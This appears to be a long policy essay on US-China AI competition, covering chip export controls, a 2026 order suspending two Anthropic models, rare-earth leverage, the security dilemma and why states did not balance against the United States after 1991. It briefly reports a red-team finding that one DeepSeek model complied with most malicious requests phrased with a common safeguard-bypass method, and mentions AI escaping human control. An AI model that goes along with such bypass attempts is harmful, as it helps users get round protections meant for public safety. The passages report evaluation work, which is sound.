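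Few countries could fall back on their own data centers. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found data centers specialized for AI in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of those that other companies and institutions used for AI work.

The panopticon effect, in which a state gathers intelligence from networks it can access, could be just as useful to a leader in AI. People give AI models their computer code, business plans and drafts of official documents. A government that could demand those records might learn what foreign companies and ministries were working on, much as American agencies once learned from email and phone networks. It would have to do this secretly, since customers who found out might leave.

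### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government restricted those too. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as tightening ever since, though "in fits and starts".

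In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to the whole world. About 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought almost none, and the rest would have faced limits. Poland, a NATO ally, protested its place in the middle group. That May, after complaints from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

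The new administration put more effort into selling. In July 2025 President Trump ordered an American AI exports program to help companies sell complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. In December the United States launched Pax Silica, the partnership on AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia were among the first to sign, while the Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. By Farrell and Newman's reasoning, both efforts should strengthen American hubs, since a country that has built its services on American AI will find it harder to leave. But governments will rely on American AI only if they expect the United States to keep supplying it.

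That December, Trump also announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Critics replied that powerful chips were the one thing China lacked, and that the sales would provide them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, which suggests that they took the supporters' argument seriously.

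US chip controls on China have had mixed results. Chinese companies are short of chips, but their models have stayed within months of the best. It is hard to know how close they would be without the controls. The United States used the controls to hold China back, and didn't offer to lift the main ones if China changed a particular policy. Holding a rival back is easier than forcing it to change its policy.

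### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that let AI developers volunteer advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. It restored them on July 1, as the legal site Lawfare recounted in October. In the meantime, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted.

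According to Anthropic, the US government was worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards. The government made no demand of any foreign state, so the episode is poor evidence about whether a cutoff would make a state give in. But it showed that the United States could cut off the whole world's access to a leading model in about a day.

The legal basis was weak. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department most likely relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs a license for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used that power against particular chip buyers, but never against all foreigners. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the diffusion rule would have created a control category for model weights. By abandoning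 that rule, the administration had given up a more natural legal tool. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it.

The order fits Farrell and Newman's second condition closely. The United States had authority over the hub but couldn't use that authority precisely, because Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users. The order therefore affected American customers too. With identity checks and a clear law, a future government could make a far more useful threat, because it could cut off one country without affecting the rest.

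Allies lost access on the same terms as rivals. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the lesson for other countries was not to build their future on American AI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. These predictions were made within weeks of the event, and a 19-day suspension may not outweigh the better quality of American models. It could still affect governments' decisions about systems they expect to rely on for decades.

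### The rule on remote access

American controls restricted where chips could go, but a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in a data center abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model this way, using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

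The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that it announced on November 15, 2026, and that took effect on November 19 (BIS 2026). Suppliers of advanced American chips now need a license if they know that the data center receiving them will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future supplies.

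The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. OpenAI had access to more than 2,000 times the threshold in 2025. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across linked sites.

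The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it generally exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. American companies could therefore own more of the data centers in those countries, which would give the United States more control over cloud services there. Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica, so joining the partnership did not guarantee unrestricted access to chips.

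Losing access to overseas computing power could slow Chinese AI companies considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. With releases a year apart, its newest model would on average be six months old instead of three. At the recent pace of progress, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows by a factor of about 1.8 in those three extra months.

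Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next main model in November but might not release it until 2027. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, so the chip rule isn't the only cause. Z.AI did release a smaller model that it says performs as well as ones about three to four times the size. If so, a chip shortage may be pushing Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, a skill that would still be valuable if they later got more.

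### China's rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earth metals. In May the resulting shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a factory in Chicago for about a week. Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted in June that China had "cornered the market", as Farrell recalls in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. The United States restricted sales to China of the software that engineers use to design chips, then lifted the restriction in July after the two governments reached a deal that included rare earths. In Foreign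 Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman describe that deal as the moment when the United States began to learn what it was like to be the target of its own methods.

China went much further in October 2025, adding five more metals to its export controls and claiming authority over goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths. This copied the method the United States had used on chips. The new rules would also have required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping that autumn, China suspended these rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

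The truce is fragile. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to January 10, while the two governments negotiated a longer agreement. The April licenses remain in force and cover metals that missile and drone makers need. China has also suspended until January 27 a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms companies use, but it has kept its ban on selling to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

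China's pressure over rare earths is the clearest case so far of one AI power using a chokepoint to make another back down. It worked partly because China asked for something limited and could offer relief at once. The same threat would be less useful for stopping AI research, since data centers need fairly small amounts of rare earths. It could do more harm to a country leading in AI that was trying to use better AI in drones, missiles and robots, which need motors with strong rare earth magnets.

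### Sovereign AI and the middle powers

Many governments have responded with programs for sovereign AI, meaning AI whose chips, data centers and models they control. In October 2025, South Korea arranged to get more than 260,000 Nvidia chips for its government and companies, and the European Union is funding very large data centers. Segal isn't sure that such independence is realistic for most countries. If AI begins to improve itself and progress continues to require enormous amounts of energy and money, the middle powers may never catch up.

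These programs mostly run on American chips, so they don't end the dependence, but they would make a cutoff take effect more slowly. A country that rents a closed model could lose access within hours, while one that owns its chips and runs an open-weight model could keep working for years without new supplies. This protection would disappear if the chips had a hidden off switch. Some American lawmakers want exporters to add a way to check where chips are, and in July 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia to ask about possible back doors. Nvidia denies that its chips have any.

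Chinese open-weight models make this kind of independence affordable as long as China keeps publishing them. China is also developing its own chips, but progress has been uneven. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

Negele and colleagues expect Europe to face a choice between depending heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. They think Europe's main sources of leverage would give it only limited influence. The obvious one is ASML, but a Dutch ban on its sales to American allies would also hurt European customers, and the United States could respond by withholding parts that ASML needs.

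Several middle powers acting together would be in a stronger position. The most advanced American chips depend on Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, so the United States can't control the supply of these chips without those countries. That gives them some protection against extreme demands as long as American companies can't make the same things at home. A country that leads in AI might be able to shorten that time considerably.

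Most other countries supply nothing the leader would miss. Today a cutoff would probably do them little harm, because their economies don't yet depend on AI. If AI came to do half of a country's office work, a cutoff would be like losing half its office staff overnight. The leader could then demand votes at the United Nations, military bases or a ban on its rival's technology, and a small country might well agree. It would be much less likely to accept foreign rule, since even a severe loss of income is usually easier to bear.

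### Whether pressure teaches others to avoid it

Farrell and Newman expect that a state that uses its hubs against others will weaken those hubs over time, because the targets will look for alternatives. Their example is ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2018. The ban seems to have persuaded China's government that it needed its own chip industry. They also cite Daniel Drezner's argument that the greatest danger for the United States would be losing its allies, the countries best able to build rival networks.

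A government's choice resembles buying insurance. Paying for a substitute makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, *L* is how much the cutoff would cost, and *C* is the yearly cost of the substitute. If a cutoff would cost $100 billion and a substitute costs $5 billion a year, the substitute is worth buying once the chance of a cutoff passes 5 percent. A government that put the chance at 1 percent before June 2026 and at 10 percent afterward would have gone from rejecting the substitute to buying it. The same calculation explains why the leader's best strategy might be to sell cheaply, seem reliable and save its threats for something important.

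A country that wants to replace a foreign supplier can take many years to do it. China restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan spent years finding other suppliers. By common estimates it cut China's share of its imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, so it was still badly exposed more than a decade later. The United States waited until 2025 to buy a large stake in its only major rare earth mine. Chips are harder to replace than metals, and China has been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2018.

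If AI progresses gradually, other countries will have time to end their dependence on the leader, and a leader that often uses a chokepoint will probably lose more than it gains. But a leader that expected an intelligence explosion might not care about losing its customers ten years later. It could cut its rivals off from chips, cloud services and models all at once and try to pull ahead before they recovered. Rivals would keep the chips they already owned, and China could stop its rare earth exports the same day. A nuclear-armed rival might also see the cutoff as a threat to its survival.

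## Declared aims of AI dominance and how rivals read them

How a government reacts to a chip cutoff or a new data center depends partly on what it thinks its rival wants. American leaders say they want to dominate AI. Chinese leaders say they want China to lead the field and use AI throughout its economy. They also say no country should monopolize the technology. Each government has reasons to doubt the other's stated aims.

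### Official statements and what they commit

President Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Six months later, introducing his AI Action Plan, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rendall and colleagues record his September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Most of the action plan concerns data centers, exports, standards and regulation, which is consistent with seeking leadership in AI, the mildest degree of dominance. But Trump has never said how large a lead would be enough, so foreign governments have to guess how much dominance he wants.

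In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set its best-known AI goal, to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Its AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is mostly about using AI and sets a target of 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies in its guidance for the current five-year plan.

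| Statement | Date | What it commits |
|---|---|---|
| US commission's proposal for a Manhattan-style AGI program | November 2024 | Nothing by itself; it asks Congress for multiyear contracts and funding for AI companies |
| Trump's executive order | January 2025 | A review of Biden's AI policies and an action plan within 180 days; no new money |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | More than 90 recommended federal actions, with separate orders on data center permits, exports and government purchases; no new money |
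| China's AI development plan | July 2017 | Targets for ministries and local governments, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Principles only |
| AI Plus | August 2025 | Adoption targets and instructions to ministries and local governments |
| China's five-year plan | 2026 to 2030 | Priorities for state research and investment |

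If the United States is in an AI race, private companies are paying for most of it. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Chinese government's largest chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion, to invest over several years. Chinese companies also spend their own money, so these two figures don't measure the whole spending gap between the countries.

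### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. Many steps a state takes to protect itself, such as building up its army, make its neighbors less safe. The neighbors can't see its intentions, so they arm too, and the first state then feels it was right to worry.

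Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. A fortress doesn't threaten neighboring states because it can't be used to invade them, but a tank can defend a border or cross it. If attack also has the advantage, even a peaceful state has to arm as an aggressor would, so its neighbors can't tell which it is.

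He compared the problem to a stag hunt, in which the hunters do best by working together but each may give up if he expects the others to. Suppose two governments can each either race for superintelligence or hold back. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a government should hold back only if

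4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

So *p* must be more than two-thirds. Both governments would prefer that nobody raced, but either would race if it were only 60 percent sure that the other would not.

If both governments came to believe that falling behind means permanent domination, and valued it at −6 instead of 0, each would have to be 89 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Talk of decisive strategic advantage can therefore make a race more likely even if nobody's aims have changed. If the governments also believed that a race between them could end with both losing control of AI, and so valued a race at −4 instead of 2, the threshold would fall back to two-thirds. Rendall and colleagues hope for roughly this effect when they urge both governments to take loss of control seriously.

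A state can also make the opposite mistake and show restraint toward a government that does want to dominate others, which may take it as weakness. Firmness might stop such a government but would only alarm a frightened one, so the better choice for the United States and China depends largely on which kind of rival each faces.

### Why AI makes intentions hard to read

AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead. Each might also have secretly hacked the other's networks. Both could then enter a crisis expecting to win.

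The same AI can also be used for defense or attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst saw the same model as a weapon, and wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic expects that a government could put a new military capability into use "in weeks, not years", which would leave a rival little time to find out what it was for.

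Other features of AI make the dilemma less severe. Large data centers are easy to see from space, and governments can estimate how many chips a country has. Companies sell access to most of their best models, so foreigners can test them, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. As Rendall and colleagues point out, neither country's AI work is yet as secret as nuclear weapons work was. If the leading projects moved into secret military facilities, each side would know much less about the other's progress and would probably assume the worst.

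### What company leaders have argued

AI companies have helped shape how the American government sees the competition. In August 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic made the most detailed case in its *2028* paper, published on May 14, 2026, while Trump was visiting China (ThePrint, *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028*, 2026).

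The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, and democracies have a commanding lead. Anthropic thinks such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, American policymakers have done too little, and Chinese companies have caught up or pulled ahead.

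Anthropic gives three main reasons for preferring an American lead. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. AI will also affect the military balance. Finally, if the United States and China were nearly level, companies might rush out new models without testing them properly. According to the paper, Chinese developers already publish less about safety, and only three of 13 leading ones had released any safety evaluations by 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

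Jeffrey Ding, whose book on technology and great powers stresses the spread of inventions, compared Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring evidence against them. The criticism seems too harsh for the paper's findings on safety testing, which are specific and easy to check. It is fairer when applied to the paper's claim that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A government that is far behind may see an agreement as a way to keep it there. The Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy while only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

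Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back competitors that offer cheaper models. Chinese readers are therefore unlikely to treat the company as neutral, though its commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". By this reasoning, a two-year lead would allow much more time for safety work than a lead of a few months. But American companies would need to know how big their lead was, and estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to 11 months, depending on the models and the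 measure. The companies would also have to be willing to give up their lead when the time came.

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei goes straight from a Chinese lead in AI to military domination, leaving out the factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers that AI-driven drones would require. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI could escape human control and then assume that it would obey whichever government owned it. This second objection is only partly fair, because Amodei does expect Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI. It applies better to American projects, which Amodei says are "carefully preventing" that risk.

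### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that, as far as anyone can tell, China isn't racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors sincerely believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a small group of officials, at least one of whom had studied existential risk at Oxford, did much of the work on the 2022 chip controls. After ChatGPT came out that November, key members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI.

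Jacob Stokes is more cautious in his August 2026 CNAS report on AGI. He offers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

The Chinese government's treatment of American chips is good evidence against a race to superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence was close and would decide who ruled the world should want every powerful chip it could get. Yet Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 after Trump allowed its sale. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in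 making them. The Chinese government seems willing to accept slower progress in AI now so that it will depend less on the United States later. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to sell the chips.

Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI or superintelligence. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. According to the White House, Moonshot went abroad to use Nvidia chips it couldn't get in China.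 Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of drones, though it could do this without any interest in superintelligence.

Chinese companies are probably trying to reach AGI, and their government wants them to do well. Little public evidence suggests that the government has a crash program for superintelligence or expects to dominate the world with it. But a secret program might leave few traces, and a shortage of chips can make a country look less interested than it is. The government could also change its mind quickly, particularly if it came to believe what American officials say about what the winner of an AI race would gain.

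In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States and China are competing in several contests at once and could each win some of them. He expects the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced models and services, but thinks China could gain ground by selling slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and by putting AI into robots, vehicles and factories. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" division of the field between the two countries. This fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI.

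If Kahl is right, neither the United States nor China is likely to dominate the other through AI. His argument assumes that a lead in one area won't carry over into the others. An intelligence explosion could change that, because the country with the best models could use them to design better robots, chips and weapons. China's strength in manufacturing would still matter, but the United States might have time to build its own factories. Kahl's argument therefore fits gradual progress much better than a sudden jump.

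Daniel Remler of CNAS also wants Americans to stop thinking in terms of a race, but for a more hawkish reason. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), he argues that Chinese AI systems threaten American security however far behind they are, so policymakers should measure the danger directly.

### How Chinese officials and analysts read American aims

Chinese officials were warning against dominance through AI well before Trump made it American policy. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his action plan, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a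 few countries and companies. He proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

These statements also serve China's interests. A country that can't buy the best chips gains from any rule against withholding them, and poorer countries like to hear that they have a right to AI. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear. China's spending on domestic chips is better evidence that its leaders expect the United States to use its control of technology against them.

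An article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based site, shows how American policy can look more coherent from outside than it is. It describes orders issued from Trump's first term to July 2025 as one continuing strategy for leadership in AGI, and presents the Stargate project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. But President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at Trump's White House, and Trump later revoked the order.

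In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's behavior as more planned and coordinated than it is. Americans may make this mistake when they treat every Chinese AI company as an arm of the Communist Party. The party does have great power over Chinese companies, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also compete with each other for customers and engineers.

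Chinese planners can find more worrying material in American policy research. Stokes doubts that AGI is China's main goal, yet he recommends a simulation to work out when and how American officials would try to block a Chinese AGI project. He also advises the United States to prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. These precautions look sensible from Washington, but a Chinese officer who read them would have good reason to recommend more secrecy, better defenses and similar plans against American projects.

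### The AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. The two countries had last held such talks in Geneva in 2024, without much result. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials thought the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Better information could ease the security dilemma, but Chinese officials could also become careful about what they reveal.

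Officials held the first new dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But the Chinese announcement still used "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House was using "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so its announcement didn't commit either country to discussing AI that surpasses humans.

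In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two sides share ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

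Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, a few days after the United States announced its rule restricting Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more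 narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, American officials could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack. Whether China believed them would depend on how much it already trusted them. A promise to keep humans involved is hard to check, because a military could remove the human with a software change, or have one officer approve hundreds of targets an hour.

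Neither measure would show one government how capable the other's best AI was or what the other government planned to do with a lead. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that keeping it didn't conflict with the agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

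## Why other states did not balance against the United States after 1991

Governments that fear American dominance in AI could join forces against it. Many scholars expected something similar after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States far stronger than any other country. But over the next two decades, the major powers formed no military alliance to oppose the United States.

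### The prediction that failed

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest could endanger them all, so they have good reason to balance against it. European states balanced against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential modern advocate of balance-of-power theory, expected other powers, alone or together, to balance American power (*The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, 1993). That same year, Christopher Layne predicted that the world would go from one great power to several between 2000 and 2010.

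The American lead grew after 1991. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) recounts that Russia declined and Japan stagnated in the 1990s while the American economy boomed. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about a quarter of world output in the mid-1990s and just over 30 percent in 2001. It accounted for more than a third of world military spending in the late 1990s. By 2004–05 its share was over 47 percent (Paul, 2005, *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*), and it did 60 percent of the world's military research and development. Estimates at the time put China and Russia's combined military spending at about an eighth of America's. Yet neither they nor France, Germany or India responded by greatly increasing military spending or forming a military alliance.

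Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), replied that his theory could predict that a balance would return, but not when. Earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could quickly form a new balance, whereas the Cold War left only one. He expected Japan to build nuclear weapons eventually, which it still hasn't done. He was much more accurate about China, which he said would become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competent. But a prediction without a date is hard to refute, and it is of little use to anyone who wants to know whether an AI leader would meet resistance within five years.

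### A lead too large to close

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity would last because the American lead was too big for other states to balance against. They could combine their forces in theory, but an alliance uses its resources much less efficiently than a single state. Its members have to agree on who pays and who commands, and any of them may leave. He thought the main threat to the system was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

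*World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2008) argues that balance-of-power theory explains why states try to prevent any one state from becoming dominant. The theory gives little reason to expect them to oppose a state that is already far ahead, because doing so is expensive and will probably fail.

Paul objects that in the nuclear age a coalition needs only a rough balance, and he doesn't see why China and Russia together couldn't have achieved one. Another problem is that most European governments let their military spending fall. If other states had been frightened but outmatched, at least some of the rich ones should have armed as fast as they could afford to. The size of the American lead may explain why a coalition would have failed, but not why these governments seemed so relaxed.

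### Why other states felt safe

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory offers a reason. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that states balance against threats, which depend on how strong a state is, how close it is, how well equipped it is to attack, and how aggressive it seems. The theory explains why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was closer to them, and they feared it more.

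The theory faced a hard test in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq without United Nations approval and claimed a right to attack states before they became dangerous. *Waiting for Balancing* (Lieber and Alexander 2005) found no balancing even then, and argued that American strategy threatened only a few governments and some terrorist groups. This is plausible, but scholars can too easily reason in a circle, taking the absence of balancing as proof that a state wasn't threatening.

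John Ikenberry puts more weight on institutions. After 1945 the United States worked through NATO and international economic bodies, which gave its allies regular chances to influence its policy. They had less to fear from a power that consulted them and had made it harder for itself to act alone. NATO's survival after the Soviet Union collapsed fits this explanation well. Waltz thought such arguments had cause and effect backward, because strong states keep institutions only while they find them useful. In 1971, for example, the United States abandoned the postwar currency system when it no longer suited American interests. Ikenberry's explanation also works better for Germany and Japan than for Russia and China, which had little say in American policy and still formed no alliance against the United States.

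Nuno Monteiro, whose *Theory of Unipolar Politics* measured American superiority, puts more weight on nuclear weapons. A major power that can retaliate against any attack doesn't need allies to survive, so it can tolerate a much stronger state. Paul makes a similar argument and adds that the United States gave no material support to separatists in Russia, China or India. He also thinks Vietnam and Afghanistan had convinced every major power that nobody could permanently occupy a country whose people resisted.

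The obvious objection is that the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet each still spent enormous sums to offset the other. Paul replies that they were competing over the independence of their allies, and that each thought the other wanted to change the whole international order. If so, nuclear weapons make states relaxed about a stronger rival only when the rival also seems to have limited aims.

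States without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector were much less safe. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011/12) found that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. US opponents included Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban, and no great power was willing to fight for any of them. Such states have a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, as North Korea did successfully.

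### Distance and sea power

The five rulers against whom Europeans formed their famous coalitions all had large armies on the European mainland. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions often formed against a dominant land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. The more naval power was concentrated in one state, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

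Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers mostly want access to markets and have less interest in conquering other great powers. A navy is also a poor tool for governing a large country. By this reasoning, the United States, with an ocean on either side, should have attracted allies instead of opponents, as it did.

States have sometimes combined against a sea power. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic went to war with Britain between 1778 and 1780, during the American Revolution. The United States after 1991 was also more than a sea power. Waltz pointed out that it kept about 100,000 troops in Western Europe and another 100,000 in East Asia. But the host governments consented to the troops and mostly wanted them to stay, which may matter more.

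### Obstacles within other states

Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2004) looks at domestic politics in the states that might have balanced. To resist a stronger power, a government has to raise taxes, draft soldiers or give up profitable trade. It will struggle to do so if its leaders disagree about the danger or are competing for office, if society is badly divided, or if the government fears being overthrown. The standard examples are Britain and France in the 1930s, which were slow to rearm against Germany even though the threat was close and growing quickly.

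Schweller's theory explains well why a frightened country might respond late, but it explains less about the 1990s, when most governments saw no American threat. It also can't easily explain why so many different countries, from democratic France to authoritarian China, behaved alike.

### Whether states balanced in softer ways

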